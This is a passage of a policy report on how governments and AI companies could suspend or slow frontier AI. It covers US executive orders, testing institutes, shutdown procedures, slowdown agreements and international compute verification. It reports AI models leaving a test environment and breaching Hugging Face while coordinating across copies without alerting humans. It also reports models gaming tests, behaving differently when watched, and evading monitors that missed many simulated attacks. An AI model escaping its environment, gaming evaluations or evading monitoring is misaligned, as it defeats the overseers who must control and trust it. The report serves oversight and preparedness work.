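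CISA, the cybersecurity agency that would carry out shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, is further behind. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, in April. According to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), CISA got full access only in June, and the White House had not yet set clear terms for its use. The US Tech Force, launched in December 2025 to recruit technical talent for the government, had hired just ten people by late May (Defense One, 2026).

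Britain's institute has been the most productive tester. Transformer notes that the companies' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. But its access depends on the companies' goodwill. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that neither company would let the institute test its new models. Better staffing is little use in an emergency if companies can refuse to let an agency test their models.

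### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

President Trump tried to secure such access for the US government on 2 June, ten days before the suspension, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, developers may ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model" and, if it is, may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

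The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models qualify. The NSA and other agencies had 60 days to prepare classified tests for this purpose. The tests cover only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the software-flaw clearinghouse the order required it to set up.

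On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives some details from sources briefed on White House meetings about the framework. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. Developers would keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, limit their own employees' access, and log who used it. Officials from several agencies would share the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

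This gives officials a useful month with a finished model, but it doesn't let them see training runs or models that companies keep for themselves. In September Axios reported that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face breach. It also reported that the White House had not let companies scan or photograph the final document, so the people expected to follow it were working largely from memory.

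Secrecy has a legitimate use here, because a published test is easier to train for, but it also has drawbacks. Semafor reported that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they knew so little about the process. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in a post on X, quoted in Fortune (2026): "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system.

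The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both writes the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency would catch its mistakes. It proposes independent checks by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for income. The centres could also supply extra staff in an emergency if they already had clearances and contracts.

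### Thin capacity and blunt responses

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that a government without enough civilian expertise will tend to respond to an AI danger in one of two bad ways. Both work at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Phillips-Robins advised President Biden's commerce secretary.

The first bad response is a crackdown. Civilian officials who cannot measure a danger or target a remedy can only offer broad restrictions. The military and intelligence agencies then take over, and they tend to favour secrecy and central control. The government bases decisions on whatever happens to come to light, which Leicht and Phillips-Robins call "governance by streetlight". Companies that expect a harsh reaction become less willing to report problems, which leaves officials with even less information.

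The second is having no options left. Governments need years to prepare vaccines and protective equipment against engineered pathogens, and they cannot recall a published model or a chip already sold abroad. Mythos was an easier case because Anthropic could restrict it while Mozilla and others repaired their software.

The June suspension cut off every user, which fits the first half of the argument fairly well. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, similarly warns in its guidance on ordinary AI systems that operators who can't see how far an incident extends may suspend far too much. The milder handling of GPT-5.6, which CAISI tested during its limited release, also supports the argument.

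But CAISI had tested the Anthropic models too, and the suspension went ahead. Better testing would probably not have helped much unless someone had to consider the results before signing the letter. Agencies therefore need a rule as well as a budget, such as one requiring a written technical assessment within 48 hours of an emergency order.

The second half of the argument depends less on staff. Officials did not need more engineers to see that a chip sold abroad would be hard to recover. Administrations allowed the sales for commercial and diplomatic reasons, and a larger CAISI would not have settled the disputes over them. Expertise would help more with open models, because testers could warn of a danger before release.

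More capacity could also lead to more restrictions. An agency with 200 testers will find more things to worry about than one with 40, and officials may use a precise tool more readily than a crude one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins partly address this by telling opponents of regulation that they will sometimes lose the argument in a crisis and should want a limited measure available when they do. Their answer seems right for cases like Mythos, which even David Sacks took seriously. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks most such alarms will be false.

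People who favour lighter regulation have reached a similar diagnosis. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the government cannot see new AI abilities coming and so can only react to them. Bailey blames part of this on the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which made it harder for the company to brief officials.

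### Evidence that should start the process

A trigger could be a test result, an incident, a report from a company or researcher, or intelligence about an attack. Test results make poor automatic thresholds, even though they look the most objective.

A low score may mean only that the testers did not find the right method. The Institute for Progress notes that a model's best performance depends increasingly on the software around it, and that evaluators have to experiment to find the best setup. A high score can also mislead, because models sometimes exploit flaws in a test instead of doing the task. CAISI's research blog, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* features, covers this kind of cheating. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

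Small samples add uncertainty. In the British test mentioned earlier, GPT-5.5 completed two of ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%, so a regulator could not sensibly have used that result to apply a rule suspending any model above 30%. Testers would need about 60 attempts to estimate a rate near 20% to within ten percentage points, and long attacks are expensive to repeat.

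False alarms are a problem even with good tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency tests 40 models a year, that a truly dangerous one appears once every ten years, and that the test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The agency would get about two false alarms a year and 0.09 real ones:

0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 2) ≈ 4%

Only about one alarm in 23 would be real, so an alarm should lead to a closer examination and should not by itself cause a shutdown. The examination could include holding back a release for a few days.

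Waiting for certainty has its own cost when ability grows quickly. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, point out that experts often misread exponential growth until it is too late, and cite epidemiologists who played down Covid-19 in early 2020. If an ability doubles every *d* months and a control has a lead time of *L* months, officials have to start when the ability reaches

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*)

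If the ability doubles every four months, a ban with a lead time of eight months, like the best-prepared example earlier, would have to start when the ability is at a quarter of the dangerous level. A suspension with a lead time of one day could wait until the ability had almost reached that level. Shorter lead times therefore let a government wait for better evidence, which reduces false alarms.

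In practice, agencies probably need several triggers with different consequences. After a worrying test result or a credible report from a competitor, an agency could send in more testers and require the company to preserve its logs. A confirmed escape or sabotage of a shutdown command could justify an immediate, short suspension. Longer measures would need several kinds of evidence and a decision by someone accountable. The difficult part is making the first step routine enough that officials take it without worrying about their careers.

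### Exercises and what they found

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) examines cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. It divides preparation into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Its main finding is that governments and companies lack a shared definition of loss of control and agreed thresholds for reacting to warning signs, so two organisations could respond differently to the same behaviour. The study recommends settling thresholds and lines of communication in advance. Because it is a review of plans, it cannot show how officials would behave under pressure.

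*Infinite Potential* (2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials dealing with a wave of cyberattacks whose source was unclear. Their choices depended on who they thought was responsible. An attack by a foreign state calls for deterrence, while an attack by an AI system acting on its own calls for finding and stopping the computers it runs on, possibly with that same state's help. RAND concluded that the government needs to be able to identify the source quickly. Role-play has limits as evidence, because the designers choose the scenario and nobody's career or life depends on the result.

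US agencies have mostly practised smaller problems. In 2024 CISA ran two tabletop exercises in which AI companies and other participants talked through security incidents involving AI. It then published a guide to sharing information voluntarily. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that fails in a high-stakes setting. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, describes the government's goal of adding AI to existing plans for responding to incidents. CAISI has since issued practices for incidents during training and evaluation.

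None of these exercises had officials write an emergency order, serve it on a real company and check that the company obeyed. Such a drill would be cheap. Officials could choose a model that a company was about to retire, order its suspension on a Friday evening and time each step. They would quickly learn whether their contact numbers worked and whether the company could separate foreign users from American ones. LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory reporting and defined government responses in place before the next major incident, and a drill is the easiest way to test them.

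### The closing of US airspace, 2001

The 9/11 Commission's report describes in detail a shutdown that worked. At 9:42 am on 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration's command centre in Virginia learned that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as its national operations manager, ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, and the sky was clear of civilian flights shortly after noon.

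One agency could see nearly all the traffic, and its controllers were already talking to the pilots, who had no reason to refuse the order. The agency had not given this order before, but its staff often halted and diverted flights for bad weather, so each controller only had to do a familiar task on a much larger scale. AI officials could gain similar practice from small, routine interventions, such as staged releases.

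The response that morning went badly wherever two organisations had to cooperate. The military got nine minutes' notice of the first hijacked plane and none of the other three before they crashed. The commission found the procedures for hijackings unsuited in every respect to what happened. American AI oversight looks more like this divided arrangement, with CAISI, BIS, CISA, the NSA, the new Super Intelligence Force and a planned ten-person safety board all having some part. Everyone except the hijackers obeyed the grounding order, and the AI companies that posed least danger would similarly be the first to obey an order.

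### The mask stockpile after 2009

The US Strategic National Stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter fine particles, during the 2009 flu pandemic. The government did not replace most of them. Funds were limited, and managers gave priority to anthrax and smallpox drugs and vaccines, which no ordinary customer would buy. That choice was reasonable at the time, since hospitals could normally order masks from suppliers.

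In March 2020 officials told Congress that the stockpile had about 12 million N95 respirators and 30 million surgical masks. They estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion, so the stockpile held about 1% of what was needed. Normal suppliers could not fill the gap because every country wanted masks at once.

The stockpile had worked in 2009, but that response depleted it. AI testing could decay less visibly. The Institute for Progress assumes that many evaluations will last for years once built, which seems optimistic when new models regularly reach the top scores on existing tests. Specialists leave for companies that pay several times more, and contacts change. An agency funded to build capacity in one good year but not to maintain it would be ready only on paper, as nuclear testing was in the 2011 estimates.

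### The Credit Suisse plan, 2023

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required the world's largest banks to have resolution plans, which set out how the authorities would take over a failing bank and keep its essential services running. Switzerland had a plan for Credit Suisse that would have let the Swiss regulator, FINMA, cancel the bank's shares and turn much of its debt into new capital.

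When customers withdrew huge sums from Credit Suisse in March 2023, the Swiss government did not use the plan. Over a weekend, it arranged for the rival bank UBS to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion Swiss francs, backed by emergency decrees, state guarantees and large central bank loans. Ministers feared that using the plan only days after several American banks had failed would set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, reviewed the case that October and concluded that the plan could have been carried out.

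Their caution may have been correct, since nobody can observe what the plan would have done. Having it ready also strengthened the government's bargaining position, because the authorities could tell the banks that there was an alternative to a sale. But the rescue they chose instead ran into legal trouble too. FINMA wrote off about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds, and in October 2025 a Swiss court found that it had lacked a sufficient legal basis for doing so, a ruling FINMA appealed.

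Officials would find ordering a halt to AI development at least as frightening as taking over a global bank, and they would have even less experience with it. They would probably look for a milder arrangement with the companies first, as the White House did with GPT-5.6. The officials meant to use Credit Suisse's plan did not do so because it was a single large step whose consequences they could not predict. Officials would find it easier to order a sequence of smaller AI measures, each of which they had used before and could reverse within days.

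## Companies' ability to stop their systems and slow down together

An AI company's own staff would have to carry out any measure officials ordered, because they know which jobs are running and where the copies of a model are. A company might also need to act before any official did, by stopping one of its own systems or agreeing with rivals to slow down. To stop its own system, a company needs good monitoring and a clear rule about who decides. An agreement with rivals takes much more preparation, and the leading companies have not yet reached one.

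### The breach of Hugging Face

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype with some safeguards switched off. The models left the test environment to look for material that would help them pass the test. According to Casar (2026), the Texas congressman who led the questioning of OpenAI, about 1,200 running copies coordinated with one another, about 700 took part in the attack, and none alerted a human. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

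| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Monitoring flags odd network activity | OpenAI's on-call staff trace it to a test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that models have taken over an internal service | They take the service offline and tighten access; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and contains the attack, and discloses it on 16 July |
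| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI | Staff stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the breach | It tells Hugging Face, and the public a day later |
| 23–25 July | Containment widens | OpenAI shuts down the prototype's whole family and locks away the weights |
| 29 July | Staff find one more checkpoint from the family | They shut it down |

Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring flagged the attack, but the company did not know who was behind it. ITPro reported that when its staff tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards hindered the analysis. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected.

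OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first data theft, while investigating a separate alert. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had saved and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI address in its own investigation.

OpenAI could have stopped the tests on 27 June. Its staff saw the activity, understood roughly where it came from and decided to let it continue. In May, another team had seen models reaching the internet, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize how serious the models' coordination was. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

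Staff ended the tests quickly once they decided to, but finding everything related to the prototype took until 29 July, ten days after the alert. An official who ordered a company to switch off a model would face the same problem, because the order would have to cover the model's checkpoints and any models derived from it, and the company might not have a complete list.

### The thirty-minute rule

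On 31 August OpenAI answered questions that Casar and dozens of other members of Congress had sent about the breach. It said that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). For now the procedure depends on people:

1. An automated monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before acting, along with its actions. It looks for signs such as deception or attempts to get around safeguards.
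2. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page them at any hour.
3. The staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. They can end the experiment at any point.
4. If they cannot rule out a real problem in that time, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

A pause should therefore begin within about an hour of the monitor spotting something. More importantly, staff who are unsure about a test now need a reason to let it continue. In June, they let a suspicious test run because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

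Pausing the models within an hour would have cut off most of the two-day intrusion in July, but it would not have prevented all the damage. On 11 July the models were sharing working Hugging Face credentials less than half an hour after they first extracted data from its servers. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that judgement concerns an incident its engineers had already studied closely.

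The procedure starts only if the monitor detects something. Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time, Axios reported. The evaluation group METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

Outsiders also know little about how often these systems fail. OpenAI did not give Congress the logs. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, investigated the breach, but Casar objected that they had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. He said that OpenAI had not disclosed how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access, or whether it had told any government agency about the breach. Anthropic did not disclose how often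 its internal models had acted outside their limits either, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep shutdown controls, but officials must rely on a company's own account of how long a shutdown takes until someone outside the company times one.

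Staff would probably be more willing to use a shutdown control if it could stop only part of a system. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. Someone deciding at 3 am has less reason to hesitate if they can stop a single agent instead of every experiment in the building.

### Why one company will not slow alone

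Companies sometimes stop on their own. Altman said the July breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after another agent escaped. It said this came "at a real competitive cost". A company may be able to pause for a few weeks, but a longer pause would give rivals time to overtake it.

Axios has described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, although both would do better if they cooperated. The table shows an example with invented payoffs for two companies. Company A's payoff comes first in each pair.

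| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore races in either case, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 1, but if both had slowed, each would have gotten 3.

A penalty can change this. Suppose the companies agree to slow down, a company that breaks the agreement faces a penalty *F* if caught, and inspectors detect breaches with probability *q*. Cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement then has an expected payoff of 4 − *qF*, which is less than 3 when *qF* exceeds 1. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 2. The same penalty deters A from racing even if B races, because A then gets 1 − *qF* by racing and 0 by slowing. The agreement therefore depends on inspectors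 who can detect breaches and on somebody who can impose the penalty.

The payoffs also depend on how dangerous the companies think racing is. Suppose A believes its racing adds a 10% chance of a disaster with a payoff of −20 for A. Racing against a partner who slows is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, and A would rather slow even without a penalty. If B were already racing, A's racing might add only another 2%, so it would be worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, against 0 for slowing, and A would race as well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to give the danger similar weight. He wrote in September that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A company that believes this needs less of a penalty to slow down, but it still needs to know what its rivals are doing.

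### A measure and a way to check it

On 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on the companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that they would negotiate together and let third parties verify. The five signatories sponsored the AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California. They did not propose a measure or a limit.

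In November Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure because new abilities mainly emerge as text prediction improves. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that came next. Lower scores are better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the score on OpenAI's private test code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right fragment rose from 37% to 47%.

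Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%. He proposed that developers agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people, which would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

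Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with figures showing how much perplexity can miss. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, both score about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal index of ability puts them at 127 and 142.5, The Rupture Brief reports. The difference came from later training. Kaplan warned that a cap on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own figures also show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so a limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

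Companies also cannot compare their scores directly, because each tests on its own code and splits text into fragments differently. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word, which lowers its score per fragment. Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 210. A company that splits the passage into 300 fragments scores 0.70, while one that splits it into 400 scores about 0.53 and seems far past the limit. That gap is much larger than the one between 0.76 and Pachocki's danger zone.

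A fairly simple fix for this problem is to divide the loss by the number of characters and have an outside body test every company's model on the same secret text. The objection about later training is harder to meet. A joint limit would probably need direct tests of ability alongside perplexity, as Pachocki's phrase about other measurements allows. Kaplan's post also raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies, who could check the scores and might also see training that the scores don't reflect. They would need far more access than METR and Redwood had in August.

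### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down might be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn deals between competitors to limit output without considering their benefits. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. European Union law is more explicit, since the treaty's list of forbidden agreements includes those that limit technical development.

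AI companies could probably agree lawfully on how to test models, because industries often set joint safety standards. Agreeing on when to train the next model would be much riskier legally. The US Justice Department can tell companies by letter in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but the letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages.

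The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against competition suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies, but the agreement took effect almost five months after the president delegated the authority. To use it for AI, a president would also have to argue that slower development served national defence. Officials could shorten the lead time by drafting such an agreement now.

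Companies can avoid the problem by lobbying together for a law that limits them all. The Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since 1961, even when the companies stand to gain from it.

### Ending the slowdown

Companies would be reluctant to sign an agreement that had no way to end, and could easily abandon it if they did. The state legislators want the companies to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for ability. Pachocki gives a more concrete example of a milestone, a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Neither proposal specifies who would judge whether the condition had been met. If the companies judged it themselves, they would be deciding whether their own products were ready to sell.

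Companies would also keep buying chips and improving their methods during a slowdown, so models might advance suddenly once it ended. A series of small limits, each with its own condition, would reduce that risk. This is an advantage of the plan for evolving limits, although OpenAI has not yet proposed a number.

### Preparing for a law or replacing one

Voluntary limits can lead to official rules and also make laws that cover everyone less likely, as happened with genetic engineering. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers complied, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. The National Institutes of Health turned these into official guidelines in 1976, but the guidelines bound only scientists who received federal money. Congress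 then debated several bills that would have covered everyone and passed none, partly because scientists argued that the guidelines were enough.

The scientists were probably right, since the feared accidents did not happen. But their pause was easier to keep than an AI slowdown would be. They were a small community with little money at stake, and a government agency could withdraw a laboratory's funding. No agency has comparable leverage over the largest AI companies.

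Several people behind the AI proposals say they also want laws. The legislators wrote that their framework would not replace government action, and Pachocki wants voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. But the companies still control much of the information. The Next Web observed in August that everything Congress was asking about had come from a blog post by the company responsible, and that Congress had held no hearing and issued no subpoena.

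Voluntary measures help governments legislate when they give officials something they can build into law. A legislature could build on OpenAI's published scores by requiring every developer to report scores on a common test, or on its thirty-minute rule by requiring developers to pause when staff cannot explain an alert. A private agreement with private logs would give officials very little to work with and could make a law seem less urgent.

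## Verification that rival states would trust

A law that bound every American developer would not stop developers abroad. This hardly matters for a short suspension, because rivals gain little in a few weeks. In a halt that lasted for years, each government would have to remain confident that the others had stopped too, even while its own companies and generals pressed it to resume.

Proof of compliance matters more between states than between companies because states are harder to punish. A regulator can fine a company that breaks an agreement, but nobody can reliably fine the United States or China. The main penalty for a state that cheats is that the others find out and restart their own work. That deters cheating only if the others find out before the cheater has built a lead they cannot close, so verification has to be fast as well as accurate.

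### What inspectors would have to prove

Under a halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would need to establish that a state:

- has no large stock of AI chips outside its declared sites
- does no forbidden training at those sites
- runs no undeclared research programme to get the same ability from fewer chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for the tasks that involve chips. It covers work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. The inspected state declares what its clusters are doing. Inspectors then check that the declared work took place, that the rules allow it, that the clusters did nothing else, and that no clusters are missing from the declaration.

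A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors would catch forbidden training at a declared site 98% of the time but would find a hidden site only 40% of the time. The cheater would build a hidden site, and the system would be about 40% effective. Using several methods for the same check helps, since two independent methods that each found 40% of hidden sites would together find 64% (1 − 0.6²), and six would find 95%. But real methods are never fully independent, because staff loyal enough to lie to inspectors might defeat several at once.

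Hidden research is the hardest to rule out, because a small team can do some of it with few chips and no special building. Barnett and colleagues' inventory gives tracking key researchers a high technical grade, and gives a medium grade to monitoring their work and to defining which research to forbid. But a government that tracked where its scientists went and whom they worked for would be restricting people who had broken no rule.

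### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and arranged the available methods in six layers. Each layer could check compliance by itself if it worked fully.

| Layer | What it observes | What the inspected state might reveal | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data that the chip runs | Little if the features are sound, but the chip's maker may have to disclose its design | Chips that both sides believe are secure |
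| Taps on the network between chips | Data passing between chips or servers | Potentially model weights and user data | Suitable taps, and a way to match traffic to declared work |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use, temperature and similar signals | Little from the sensors, more from the checks that go with them | Accurate models of how much power each kind of work needs |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Trade secrets, if employees say too much | Little, but their effectiveness is uncertain |
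| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Trade secrets, if questions stray | Little, but their effectiveness is uncertain |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, satellites and intercepts can find | Unlimited, since the state has not agreed to it | Little, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Features inside the chip would give the most detailed evidence, but a rival would have to trust the chip's designer. Security features in commercial processors have a mixed record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in such features in its own and AMD's products in 2024. Flaws in a chip's circuits usually can't be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

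Taps and sensors avoid this problem because engineers can add them to existing data centres and both sides can take sample devices apart. A tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors would have to keep only random samples of the data. The traffic must also be readable, which means giving decryption keys to a device that a rival helped to design.

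Sensors support a method called compute accounting. Inspectors add up the hours that every chip at a site was active, subtract the hours that the declared work should have taken, and investigate the rest. The declared work should take

chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

A chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical speed that it achieves, ranges from under 1% to about 90%. If inspectors assume 50% and an honest operator manages only 40%, a fifth of its chip-hours will look unexplained. If the operator secretly manages 60%, it can finish the declared work early and hide a sixth of its chip-hours.

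The margin of error in compute accounting determines which rules inspectors can check. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours at full speed, or 0.4% of that total, so it would fall within a 1% margin of error. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 39% of the month's chip-hours, and an operator would need more than three years to hide it within the same margin. Compute accounting therefore works much better for a limit near today's frontier than for the treaty's limit.

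Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work and compare the results to check that it took place. They would need a cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and run the machines, and the inspected state would control what information left the cluster, ideally little more than a yes or no. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that workable schemes need a data centre that both sides have verified, as well as special hardware.

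Methods that rely on people need the least preparation. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini models, and many more people build and maintain the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that every relevant employee regularly visit an office run by the inspectors, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. A state could still give a secret project to a small, closely watched group. As AI systems do more of the research, such a project will need fewer people, and these methods will weaken.

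Baker and colleagues propose developing the tools and running pilots, then having the best available attackers try to break them, and only then manufacturing them in quantity. They expect the technical layers to be open to evasion until that work is well advanced. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. Engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor, the sealed device that sits beside an AI chip, in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most other methods need years of research.

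Funding has been a constraint. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The grants they could identify for research on guarantee processors totaled $4.1 million in 2024. Another $2 million to $10 million was expected for a wider group of chip-based methods.

### Telling training from inference

A halt that let people keep using existing models would require inspectors to distinguish training from inference on the same chips. The two differ in power use and data traffic. In training, many chips each do a step of work, exchange corrections to the model's weights, and begin the next step together, so their power use rises and falls in unison and a great deal of data moves between them. In inference, small groups of chips answer requests that arrive irregularly, and only the text of the question and answer has to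 pass in and out of each group.

An inspector can look for this difference in the electricity a chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises two earlier studies that trained software on labelled examples of both kinds of work. One identified training with 97% accuracy and the other with 98%. Detection fell to as low as 43% against some disguises missing from those examples, although an additional test in one of the studies restored it to at least 98%.

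Kimpson tried the opposite approach, training software only on permitted work so that it would flag everything else. A probe clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current readings. The software raised an alarm when three of five consecutive five-second windows did not resemble permitted work. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that Kimpson scored, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

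That is a strong result for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably filter most of them out by looking for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run needs many chips, but Kimpson did not test this. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator tampers with it, the software can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors can sometimes expose the fault by running known training as a check. Kimpson did not test the method against an operator who keeps changing how the training is disguised.

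Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. A group writing 100,000 word fragments a second, at four bytes each, would need to send out only 0.4 megabytes a second. At that speed, sending one full update to a model with 70 billion weights, which is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, would take four days, and training needs many thousands of updates.

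The distributed training methods described earlier reduce this obstacle. A group of 128 H100s could also train a model on its own. Running at full speed, it would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months, although 10²⁶ would take nearly 25 years. Like compute accounting, slow connections are much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one.

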